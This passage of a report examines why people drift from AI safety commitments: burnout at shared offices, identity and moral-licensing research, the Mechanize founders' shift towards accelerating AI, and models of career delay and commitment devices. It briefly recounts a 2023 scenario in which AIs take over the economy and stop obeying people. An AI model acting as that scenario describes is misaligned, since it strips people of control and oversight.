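Interviewees who liked the community less also took part in it less, but this didn't seem to affect private acts such as donating. Nine of West's interviewees blamed some departures on poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict. One thought personal conflict nearly always played some part when a heavily involved person left. If someone in a non-safety job knows only four people in the field, falling out with one of them could be enough to make them leave.

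Some MATS alumni credit other people with their commitment. One wrote that independent research was lonely and that they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety without the connections they had made. Another expected that being in the community would make them more likely to "aim big life decisions towards AI safety".

Both accounts rely on a guess about what would have happened to them otherwise, which nobody can observe. MATS could get better evidence from its own records by following up the 15% of respondents who had made none of the kinds of connection it asked about. It could check whether they were less likely to be working on safety a few years later than others who had seemed equally promising when they applied. Even then, enthusiasm could explain the difference, because the keenest trainees may have made the most friends.

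### When work and friends are the same people

In the summer of 2026, a university organiser saw a fair amount of burnout during a residency at Constellation, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area for people from many AI safety organisations. People could work, eat lunch and live with AI safety colleagues, then see them again at an evening event. The organiser enjoyed much of this, but thought it made it hard to stop thinking about AI safety.

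One resident arrived with many contacts in the field and was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the safety work they had been doing before. They already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and the people around them made that harder, so workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. A senior programme manager suggested that people also burn out without very long hours because it's hard to justify a free evening if you think your work could help prevent a catastrophe.

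A survey that Julian Hazell and Spencer Greenberg discussed that year suggests the problem extends beyond one office. The respondents were about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg thought the results pointed more to long-term strain over rest, motivation and boundaries than to clinical anxiety or depression.

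The respondents chose to take part, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so. But a survey of people working in these fields leaves out anyone who has already burned out and quit. The figures also don't show that close ties were the cause, because the survey didn't compare respondents with people who do the same work but have most of their friends elsewhere. The 18 EA members were less worried about burnout. None named it as a reason they might leave, though two knew people who had left because of it.

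A non-safety job may offer some protection against burnout. Ruth's colleagues talk about fraud and football, and nobody at lunch asks her about the risk of human extinction. But she could still burn out if she spends every evening and weekend on safety research as well as doing her job.

Close ties can also make people too sure of their ideas. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its money from a major funder of AI safety, reports that funders, researchers and AI company staff in the field are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore existing research and reinvent its methods. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer was "All the people I want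 to talk to are already working with me."

Approval from friends and colleagues can keep an engineer working on safety for ten years, but it could also keep her working on a bad plan for that long, which is a problem for anyone who treats lasting commitment as good in itself. The organiser at Constellation thought family and old friends can help, because they may notice changes that newer friends miss. People in non-safety jobs have an advantage here, since most of the people they meet have no stake in the safety field's current ideas.

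### Which ties a person can keep

An employee of an AI company can easily find colleagues who worry about AI, but those colleagues may also share the company's reasons for continuing its work. Academics can sometimes create a group of their own. One MATS alum got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser planned to teach a course on safety the following term. An engineer at a payments company or a nurse on a hospital ward would probably find it harder to form a group, though a lunchtime seminar might turn up one or two interested colleagues. Given the Hong Kong result, going to an outside meeting together might do more to keep them committed than talking about AI safety at work.

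Remote collaborators are the easiest to keep after a move. One MATS alum had discussed research continuously with their mentor for almost two years. Another said that researchers they had met kept asking for comments on drafts, which helped them stay close to the latest work. These relationships began in person, so they aren't evidence that strangers could collaborate as well over video calls. Collaboration also takes time, and a parent with only half an hour free in the evening may be more useful as a reader of drafts than as a co-author.

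Local meetings require less of people but depend heavily on whoever runs them. West's interviewees suggested choosing older organisers, who are less likely to move away, keeping in touch with members individually, and letting people who move stay in the online part of the group. They also suggested groups for people in the same profession, which might suit someone like Ruth better than a general meeting at the other end of the train line.

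These ideas are all sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them keeps people in non-safety jobs committed to reducing AI risk. The closest evidence is from other causes and is fairly weak. For example, *To eat or not to eat*, a study that West quotes, found that people who still limited how much meat or other animal products they ate were more likely to have joined a vegetarian or vegan group than people who had stopped limiting them. But keen vegetarians are also more likely to join such a group, so joining may not be why they kept to their diets.

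A direct test would be fairly cheap. Several fellowships could find people who were about to start non-safety jobs and randomly offer half of them a monthly call with a safety researcher who wanted help on a project. Suppose half of those without a partner were still doing something to reduce AI risk a year later, and having a partner raised this to 65%. Using the same formula as before, each group would need about

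7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 167 people

The researchers would have to include people who never joined a call, and count only work, donations or advocacy outside the calls. Otherwise, someone who did nothing beyond the monthly calls would count as a success.

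## How identity and changes of mind affect commitment

Ruth might spend a Sunday testing a language model even with no collaborator waiting for a draft, because she thinks of herself as someone who works on AI safety. A month without doing any safety work would bother her. Economists' theories of how self-image affects behavior suggest that hers could keep her doing this work for years while she is at the payments company, but also that the job could gradually replace that self-image with another.

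### The cost of acting out of character

In the standard economic model, people choose whatever gives them the most utility, which roughly means satisfaction. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added self-image to that model. For a person j,

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P))

- Uⱼ is the person's utility.
- aⱼ stands for her own actions, and a₋ⱼ for everyone else's.
- Iⱼ is her identity, or self-image.
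- cⱼ is how she sorts herself and others into social categories, such as "safety researcher" or "banker".
- εⱼ stands for her own given characteristics, which may or may not match the ideal for her category.
- P stands for prescriptions, meaning shared ideas about what people in each category should be like and do.

Actions appear twice because they affect utility both directly and through self-image. A Sunday of research tires Ruth, which lowers her utility, but it also fits her idea of what a safety person does, which raises it. If the lost rest lowers her utility by 3 points and the damage to her self-image from skipping the research would lower it by 5, she does the research. If a promotion leaves her so tired that a Sunday of research would lower her utility by 7 points, she stops, and then loses 5 points every week for as long as she sees herself the same way.

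Akerlof and Kranton allow people some choice of category and think actions can also change prescriptions. Ruth could therefore decide that donating is enough for someone who cares about AI safety, or she could stop thinking of herself as a safety person. If she would lose 100 points once by giving up that self-image, she should do it only if she expects the mismatch to last more than 20 weeks. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests a prediction researchers could check, that people who regard a non-safety job as a stopgap should keep their old identity longer than people who expect to stay.

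Employers can also give people a new identity. In a later article on organisations, Akerlof and Kranton describe how West Point, the US Army's academy, tries to make cadets think of themselves above all as officers, so that they feel bad if they fall short. An AI company with a strong sense of mission might similarly lead an engineer to see herself as helping the careful company win. Her job title would fit that self-image, so she may lose her original identity without noticing. Ruth's employer is unlikely to offer her anything so close to her old goal, so she should feel the mismatch more than the engineer does.

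The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any behavior after the fact. It can explain Ruth working harder as protecting her identity, and her stopping as having changed it. In experiments, people given a meaningless label such as "odd" or "even" tend to give larger rewards to others with the same label, even anonymously and with nothing to gain. This supports the basic idea but does not come close to showing that identity can sustain a decade of unpaid work.

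### Inferring your values from your past

In *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, Tirole and Bénabou assume that people are sometimes unsure what they value most and work it out from their past choices, which they remember better than their reasons for making them. People therefore act partly to remind themselves who they are.

Suppose Ruth looks back in five years' time and can't recall how much she used to care about AI risk, so she puts the chance that she cared deeply at 50%. Suppose also that people who care deeply do some safety research in 60% of years, and other people in 10%. If she remembers doing research that year, the chance rises to

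0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If she remembers a year without any, it falls to about 31%. That could be a mistake. If she did nothing because she was looking after a sick parent, the year is weak evidence about her values. But if she remembers the inactivity and not the reason for it, she will conclude that she never cared much. A job she took only because there were no places in AI safety could weaken her commitment in the same way.

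According to the theory, people invest more in an identity when they have little information about themselves. Ruth gets hardly any of this information from her job, while a safety researcher gets some every working day, so Ruth learns more about herself from a single Sunday of research and has more reason to do it. People also invest more when they have a larger stake in something, such as a career, and want to see it as valuable. After ten years in fraud detection, Ruth may put her effort into being good at that instead. An engineer who has spent ten years at an AI company has a similar reason to believe that the company does good, whether or not she owns shares in it.

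In Akerlof and Kranton's model, someone who sees herself as committed to AI safety but does nothing about it feels bad for as long as she keeps that self-image. In Tirole and Bénabou's, she also concludes from her inactivity that the self-image was wrong. Researchers could ask people starting non-safety jobs to write down why they took them, then show a random half of them their answers every year. If the reminders kept more people active, forgetting would be part of why people stop.

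### Whether one good act excuses the next

Tirole and Bénabou's theory suggests that doing some safety work makes people more likely to do more. Moral licensing is the opposite claim, that a good act makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. For example, Ruth might feel that she did her share during the fellowship.

In the best-known experiment, by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had been able to reject prejudiced statements were later more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in a hypothetical hiring task. The difference between the groups was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a difference of only 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the experiment.

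Other results have replicated less well. In one study, people who wrote about their own good qualities later gave less to charity. A replication found no effect, and another team using the same writing task found that it made people more helpful.

Two early meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the average licensing effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and both meta-analyses left out studies whose authors hadn't predicted licensing. When Kuper and Bott corrected the data for publication bias, one method reduced the average to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero.

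Ferguson and colleagues included the studies earlier reviews had left out, for a total of 217 results from about 31,000 people. After a good act, people were reliably more likely to do something bad, by 0.25 standard deviations, but not reliably less likely to do something good.

This matters for Ruth because skipping a Sunday of research is a failure to do good, and the evidence that licensing causes such failures is poor. Licensing might better explain why someone who has finished a safety fellowship feels free to take a job they think is harmful, such as making models more powerful.

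Other experiments found the opposite of licensing. People who had agreed to a small request to help others were then more likely to agree to a larger one, by 0.44 standard deviations. In one experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. An organiser who wants Ruth back might therefore benefit from asking her to comment on one draft, though it is unclear whether the effect would last for years.

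People also do more good after doing something bad, by 0.27 standard deviations. An engineer who feels guilty about her work at an AI company may therefore donate more. Her donations would then be a sign that she still cares, but they could also make it easier for her to stay.

Moral licensing may depend largely on whether anyone is watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) pooled 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. Licensing was fairly strong when other people could see what participants did, at 0.51 standard deviations, and absent when nobody could, at −0.01. This suggests that people who license themselves mostly rely on their good reputation with others. If so, people are more likely to excuse later lapses after a public pledge than after a private donation. However, the experiments with observers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

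Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists other conditions that researchers have proposed. Good acts may lead to licensing if they are recent and required no sacrifice, but to consistency if they happened long ago, if they required sacrifice, or if people see them as a commitment rather than as progress. A demanding fellowship several years ago would favour consistency on all these counts. But Donnelly also warns that the conditions are not well understood, and the study behind the claim about recent acts is one of those that failed to replicate.

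### Dropping a label and dropping a goal

People can stop identifying with a movement but continue to act on its ideas. Transformer reports that siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who help lead Anthropic, have distanced themselves from effective altruism (EA). But both are among the co-founders who pledged most of their wealth to charity. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded two of EA's best-known organisations and led work on the latest version of Anthropic's policy for managing risks from its models.

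People disagree about whether Anthropic makes AI safer, but the Amodeis' distance from EA is very weak evidence that they care less about the danger. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, belonging to a high-status social category improves a person's self-image, so when EA lost status after the FTX collapse, members had a reason to stop identifying with it even if they agreed with everything it stood for. A company that sells to businesses and governments also has a commercial reason to distance itself from EA.

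Many ordinary members did the same. Moss (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, reports what people in the community said they had changed, in a survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024, just over a year after the collapse:

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
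| Permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas | 6.3% |
| Stopped going to EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
| Stopped donating | 2.5% |

About seven times as many people had stopped using the word as had stopped working on projects. Overall, 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged.

Like other surveys of the community, this one probably missed most of the people who had left altogether. If another 15 people had quit everything and ignored the survey for every 100 who responded, about 17% of the combined group would have stopped working on projects, still fewer than the 27% who would have given up only the label. Some respondents also had no project to stop, and the survey covers every EA cause, so the figures for people motivated by AI safety could be different.

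Dropping the effective altruist label could still weaken a person's commitment to the goal later. If Ruth stops calling herself an effective altruist but thinks of herself as a safety researcher, her new identity carries much the same obligations as the old one. That isn't so if she thinks of herself only as an engineer. One survey can't show which of these is more common.

### The researchers who founded Mechanize

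People can also identify with a movement while rejecting what most of its members want. Matthew Barnett says he still considers himself an effective altruist, but he disagrees with most of the community about whether to slow AI down. In April 2025, Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI progress, and announced a company called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data meant to help AI automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported on the backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

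The founders gave their reasons that October in an essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It argues that societies have little choice over which technologies they develop. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, as when Hall and Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and attempts to block a technology fail if it offers a large and quick advantage. The founders expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them, so they think the only real choice is whether to speed it up or let others build it. They also think full automation would be good because it could bring great wealth and medical cures.

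The argument from inevitability doesn't justify speeding AI up. Even if full automation is certain, a few more years might make it safer, and the essay concedes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the claim that automation is good and that sooner is better, which the essay covers only in a short section at the end. In a point-by-point rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute objects that the founders use inevitability to argue that nobody is to blame for accelerating a harmful technology.

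Barnett made a much better case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (January 2026). He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, since technologies such as aircraft became safer through widespread use. He also argues that if AI did replace humanity, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. That would be a disaster for the people alive now, but intelligent life would continue, as it might not after an asteroid strike. He therefore weighs the danger to people alive today against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

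He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. By his estimate, nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during a ten-year delay, or about 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 80 million expected deaths. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about

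100 million / 80 million ≈ 1.25 percentage points

Many critics think Mechanize's founders betrayed AI safety. Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* (2025), found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI abilities as a public good were using that work to speed AI up. Another critic publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". Some also objected that safety-minded donors had helped fund Epoch. Barnett replied that Mechanize has separate funding and doesn't plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work at Epoch. That dispute is about what the founders owed donors, and settling it wouldn't show why they hold their views.

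Mechanize's founders could have lost their commitment to AI safety only if they once had it. Besiroglu told Ngo that the three founders had never been part of the safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all of them over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but never seemed strongly in favour of it, and Lin didn't feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka disagreed and quoted a statement that AI risks are worth taking seriously, but the statement came from Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who didn't join Mechanize.

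Critics also charge the founders with motivated reasoning, or accepting a conclusion because it suits them. One critic argued that people who stake their careers, money and status on automating work will try hard not to see that they have a choice. The founders do have a stake, since they took money from well-known technology investors. The timing is some evidence against the charge, at least in Barnett's case. In April 2024, a year before the launch, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of his short posts, listed views that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. He was already spending a lot of time arguing against claims about AI risk, so the company can't have caused those views.

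Barnett's record isn't entirely consistent, though. In 2023 he described a scenario in which AIs gradually take over the economy and eventually stop obeying people, ending in human disempowerment or extinction. He called this somewhat likely and "very bad". When a critic brought it up in 2025, he said his views had changed, but less than the critic thought. He said he had meant to object to AIs seizing power by force, and would probably welcome people handing over power peacefully. The 2023 scenario did begin with a peaceful handover, but extinction would not be peaceful. He may have expressed himself badly, or he may now remember his old view as closer to his present one than it was.

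Comparing people who had similar information but different stakes would also help. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, wrote that he too had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. This suggests that something other than shares in Mechanize was changing minds, such as the evidence or colleagues' influence on one another. Sevilla also said he wanted his older relatives to live long enough to benefit from AI. Someone who gives that much weight to people alive today can favour faster AI development without being wrong about any fact.

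The best test is how the founders respond to new evidence. Barnett's figures imply a threshold for supporting a delay, so he should support a one-year delay if he came to believe it would cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points. If he raised the threshold instead, motivated reasoning would be more likely. At launch, Besiroglu and Erdil didn't expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040–2045. Zvi thinks this timeline is central to their case, because speeding up AI is much more dangerous if superintelligence is near. If such AI arrives a decade earlier than they expected, they should at least explain why their conclusion still holds.

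In the discussion under his 2026 essay, Barnett said that the abilities that make general AI agents useful also make them risky. This admission seems to go against his interests, but he made it while arguing that narrower, safer medical AI couldn't deliver the same benefits. That argument supports building what Mechanize helps to build.

On balance, Barnett's views look more like a long-standing disagreement than an excuse he made up to justify the company. There is less evidence about how Besiroglu and Erdil reached theirs. But since April 2025 all three have had a new reason to keep their views, so if they don't change their minds in future, that will be weaker evidence that they are right.

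### When a strong identity prevents correction

The founders' critics also have identities to protect. Akerlof and Kranton point out that one person's actions can threaten another person's self-image and provoke a response. If a respected colleague decides that AI is fairly safe, people who have spent ten years trying to reduce the danger may have to ask whether they wasted that time. This may explain some of the anger at Mechanize, though critics may also be angry simply because they think the company makes extinction more likely.

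Barnett complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in EA. That doesn't show the view is wrong, but people who expect to be called traitors are less likely to admit doubts. They may instead leave quietly, without telling their friends the argument that changed their minds. People with safety jobs also have a financial reason to believe the risk is large.

We should therefore apply the same tests to Ruth as to Barnett. She could write down now what would make her think AI is less dangerous, and check in two years whether any of it has happened. If she can't think of anything, her steady concern is very weak evidence about the risk.

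Suppose someone has spent every Sunday for five years on a method for detecting deception in language models, and a new experiment shows that it doesn't work. She can drop the method and start on something else if she thinks of herself as someone who tries to reduce harm from AI. But if she thinks of herself as the method's inventor, she may defend it for another five years. A yearly survey of her hours would still record her as fully committed.

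## Planning for the chance of losing commitment

People finishing a safety fellowship can't know whether they will still care about AI risk in four years, but when choosing a job they can allow for the chance that they won't. This matters most for plans that put off the useful work, such as learning to manage engineers at a bank before moving into AI safety. Someone who loses commitment after three years at the bank may have done nothing for AI safety, whereas in a safety job they would already have done three years of work on it.

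### Working now or working later

Suppose a year of direct work, meaning a job aimed at reducing AI risk, is worth 1 unit, and only work done in the next ten years counts. People in direct work have a 95% chance each year of staying committed. The expected value of starting now and working for n years is

D(n) = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05

Over ten years, that comes to about 8.03 units. The alternative is to spend k years in another job, with a chance s each year of staying committed, and then do direct work worth m units a year until the ten years are up. The expected value of this plan is

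sᵏ × m × D(10 − k)

If k is 4 and s is 95%, the chance of still being committed when the direct work begins is 81%, and the remaining six years are worth 5.30m. The plans are equally good when 0.81 × 5.30m = 8.03, so the later work must be worth about 1.9 times as much per year. If s is 85%, that chance falls to 52%, and the later work must be worth about 2.9 times as much.

The table gives the break-even value of m for other lengths of delay.

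| Years in the other job | 95% stay each year | 90% stay each year | 85% stay each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 15.1 |

All the inputs are invented. An annual rate of 95% is close to what West found among people working for EA organisations. A rate of 85% would mean losing 56% of people in five years, which is more than Todd guessed for any group. Nobody has measured the rate for safety-motivated people in non-safety jobs.

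Delay accounts for much of the 1.9. Even if nobody ever dropped out, six years of work would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much per year (10/6) to match ten years. Dropout changes the decision a great deal only if the other job makes dropout more likely. Raising annual retention from 85% to 95% for four years has the same effect as making the later work 56% more valuable.

The model undervalues the other job by counting donations and spare-time research as worth nothing. It also overvalues that job in another respect, because people learn in safety jobs too. This means m has to beat what Ruth would have been doing after several years in the field, a higher bar than what she could do on her first day.

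### When there is no safety job to take

So far the report has compared two jobs as if Ruth could take either, but she had no offer from a safety organisation. If applying takes only a few weeks, she should apply before deciding. A low chance of success is no reason to turn down an offer if she gets one.

Her chances matter more if she has to hold out for an offer. Suppose she could spend a year on applications and unpaid projects, with a 30% chance of a safety job at the end. If that failed, she would start the four-year job a year late. With a 95% chance of staying committed through the year of searching, the two plans are equal when

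0.95 × (0.3 × 7.40 + 0.7 × s⁴ × 4.52m) = s⁴ × 5.30m

The left side represents the year of searching, and the right side represents taking the other job at once. The break-even value of m falls from 1.9 to 1.1 if s is 95%, and from 2.9 to 1.8 if s is 85%. So a job that would be a mistake for someone with a safety offer can be the better choice for Ruth, even if it puts her commitment at some risk.

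But the model also assumes that a safety job will be available to Ruth in four years. If someone with an offer today would have only a 60% chance of getting one later, the later work would have to be worth 3.1 times as much at 95% retention, or 4.8 times at 85%. Before taking the other job, she could ask a few safety organisations whether they would hire someone with four years' experience in fraud detection.

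### How soon the work has to be done

The ten-year limit stands for the time until transformative AI, AI that changes the world so much that earlier plans stop making sense. *Timelines to what?* argues that people should instead ask when the most important decisions will be made, which could be sooner. On this view, someone campaigning for new laws may have less time than a researcher.

With four years in the other job, the break-even value of m depends heavily on this deadline:

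| Time until the deadline | 95% stay each year | 85% stay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 7 years | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 years | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 5, 10 or 20 years, equally likely | 1.8 | 2.8 |

If the deadline is four years away or less, no amount of skill makes up for the delay. In the last row, a one-in-three chance of having only five years hardly changes the ten-year result. Neither plan produces much when time is short, so most of the expected value comes from the cases with more time.

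Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, makes a similar argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

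Ord also suggests that a year of AI safety work may do more good now than later, because fewer people work on it now than probably will in the future. If each year's work were worth 10% less than the previous year's, the break-even values over ten years would rise from 1.9 to 2.4 and from 2.9 to 3.8.

Some people expect much less time than Ord does. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that AI research has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. Todd still thought most people shouldn't plan as if only the next three years mattered. He advised established professionals to focus on the short scenarios, and younger people to give more weight to somewhat longer ones, because their ability to help is still growing quickly.

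### How long to spend building skills

Savoie drew the opposite lesson from his count of acquaintances who had drifted. He warned against spending many years building broad skills, such as eight years before moving to an altruistic job. The model supports his warning in the eight-year case, since even with 95% retention the later work would have to be worth more than six times as much to justify the wait. He recommended learning by doing useful work, for instance by volunteering for an organisation instead of taking an unrelated degree.

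Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much more useful people become. Todd said that someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the deadline is twenty years away and someone spends the first ten in another job, they must become 2.7 times as useful to break even at 95% retention, and 8.1 times at 85%. A tenfold gain would justify the wait in both cases, but if transformative AI came in year ten, the plan would be worth nothing.

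Todd's figures are rough impressions, and they describe a job with unusual influence over AI policy. Ten years of fraud detection probably wouldn't make Ruth ten times as useful to a safety organisation. An official who drops out also leaves a post where they could have done a lot of good. The people who would gain the most from waiting therefore have the most reason to protect their commitment.

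Todd suggests that people who get no offers ask what useful skill they could learn in the next one or two years, whether at a start-up, in government or in work on another cause. This is less demanding than spending ten years building a career first. In the model, a two-year delay needs a gain of only 1.3 to 1.7 times to be worthwhile, and an engineer might well get that from learning to run a team.

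A commenter on Meissner's *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* (2018) reported that their values drifted while they trained as a nurse practitioner. They had left a charity to take the course, partly under the influence of EA writing, and had little contact with the EA community during it. They avoided talking to classmates about how much good clinicians really do, began dating people with more expensive tastes, and expected student debt to make them put salary first in their next job. This happened even though they had worried about it in advance and planned to get involved again.

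### What happened when smokers and savers bound themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now that penalizes or prevents abandoning a goal later. No experiment appears to have tested one on people trying to stick to a career plan, but good experiments have tested them for quitting smoking and saving money.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment run with a bank in the Philippines on 2,000 smokers. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account where they could deposit their cigarette money for six months but not withdraw it. Depositors then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got all their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

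Only 83 people (11%) signed up, and 66% of them failed the test. Six months later, when no one had money at stake, the bank tried to give all 2,000 a surprise test. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%.

That is a large effect for a stop-smoking programme, but the contract may not have caused it. In the largest round of recruitment, if we assume that everyone the bank couldn't test was still smoking, about two thirds of the gap came from people who had turned the account down. The offer may have prompted some of them to quit, or part of the gap may be chance. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect was due to the money and how much to the bank's staff, who visited many clients every week to collect deposits.

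A larger American trial found the same reluctance to sign up. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) assigned some smokers to programmes that paid about $800 for quitting. Others were assigned to programmes that required a $150 deposit, which they would get back with another $650 if they quit. Of those assigned to rewards, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to deposits. Rewards therefore helped more people overall. But Halpern and colleagues estimate that among people willing to accept either, deposits raised the quitting rate at six months by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did (95% interval 3.1 to 22.8).

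People can also make commitments that are too strict for them. Hofmann's *When commitment fails* studied 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. Some of them could open a savings account that required regular instalments, and choose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind. According to a summary of the same name, the account greatly increased average savings, but 55% of clients defaulted and paid the penalty.

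So a commitment device can help the minority who want one, but many of them will still fail. That is a reason for Ruth to start with small stakes. It's also a reason to doubt that offering contracts could keep most of a fellowship's graduates committed.

### Arrangements for money

The firmest commitment Ruth can make is an irrevocable gift, for instance to a donor-advised fund. If she instead keeps the money in a savings account and has an 85% chance each year of staying committed, she has a 48% chance of losing interest within four years.

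But she can't live on money she has given away. Three years of donations at her fifth-year salary would come to about $30,600, enough to cover the $700 monthly shortfall from the safety job for more than three and a half years. Someone who hopes to move into safety work should probably save enough for the move before locking up much money. After that, giving directly to a safety organisation commits the money to safety and puts it to use sooner. Todd said METR had told him it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

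Capping spending keeps a move to a safety job affordable. Ruth's spending on everything except donations rose from $3,200 a month to $6,100 over five years. If she had arranged for half of every pay rise to go into savings, she would be spending $4,950 and could take the safety job, donate a tenth of her pay and still have $450 left over each month. But she would have a smaller flat and might argue with a partner who never agreed to the cap.

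There is indirect evidence that this would work. Under a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Giné and colleagues note that employees can cancel by filling in one form, yet the scheme raises savings. It seems to rely on people leaving things as they are, so an automatic transfer on payday might help Ruth more than a firm resolution.

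Public pledges put a person's reputation at stake, so someone who makes one may later be embarrassed to change their plans, even for a good reason. Meissner recommends public commitment partly because it creates peer pressure on your future self, but also urges people not to shame those who drift. These aims conflict, since the pressure comes from expecting others to disapprove. The evidence on pledges is also discouraging. Fewer than a third of Giving What We Can's pledgers recorded a donation five years later.

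### Arrangements for time and skills

Ruth could agree to meet a friend every January, show them what she did about AI risk in the past year, and explain any change of plan. A scheduled review like this takes an evening or two a year and leaves almost all her options open. Meissner suggests reviews once or twice a year, and letters to your future self about why you cared.

The smoking experiment gives some reason to prefer the friend to the letter. The bank gave another group of smokers cards with pictures such as diseased lungs to carry as reminders. The cards had no detectable effect, and a year later fewer than half of those interviewed remembered them and knew where they were. A person is harder to overlook than a card, and Giné and colleagues cite a study in Chile in which peers who monitored one another saved more. But in Halpern's trial, programmes for groups of six worked no better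 than those for individuals, so being in a group may not be enough unless someone asks awkward questions.

A standing part-time project commits Ruth to regular hours, more firmly if a collaborator is waiting for the results. If she gives it eight hours of a forty-hour week, and those hours are as productive as full-time work, it is worth 0.2 units a year. With 85% retention, that lowers the break-even value of m for her four-year job only from 2.9 to 2.7. If the project also raised her retention to 95%, it would fall to 1.7. So a rather dull project that keeps her in touch with other researchers could be worth more than a brilliant one she does alone and gives up after a year.

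No experiment has shown that a project raises retention by nearly that much, although the Hong Kong march suggests that acting alongside other people helps. A project that exhausts Ruth could make her more likely to drop out.

The last device is to learn skills that are useful mainly for the goal. Savoie suggested that someone worried about losing commitment might study development economics instead of general economics, because fewer tempting jobs would then be open to them. In AI safety, this might mean specialising in testing models for deception or in running training programmes for safety researchers.

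This device does the most harm if it goes wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* lists weak career prospects outside AI safety among the drawbacks of work that trains and supports other researchers. That drawback may be acceptable for someone with a safety job. Ruth had no safety job, and she could have ended up with a skill that nobody would pay her to use. There also appears to be no evidence that training keeps specialists committed longer, since people who care more are more likely to specialise in the first place.

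### Writing down conditions for quitting

Ines, the engineer with shares in an AI company, needs a device that makes it easier to leave. Before her first day, she could write down what would make her resign. "If the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because by the time it happens she may have adopted her colleagues' idea of what is reckless. She needs conditions that an outsider could check:

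- The company releases a model that its own safety staff advised against releasing.
- Her manager moves her to work on making models more capable, and she can't get out of it within three months.
- She hasn't moved to a safety team by the end of her second year.
- The company asks her to give up the right to criticise it.

These conditions bind her only if someone else has a copy. They take an hour to write, but following them rigidly could mean quitting when she should stay. The safety staff might have objected to a release for a minor reason, or she might be a month away from a transfer. One solution is for her to resign within sixty days of a condition being met unless she can persuade a friend with no stake in the company that she should stay.

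Ines should also decide in advance how long she would wait for shares to vest, and could set a limit of four weeks. Otherwise there may always be another vesting date close enough to be worth waiting for. According to Axios, Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares would have vested, but few people would find that decision easy when the time came.

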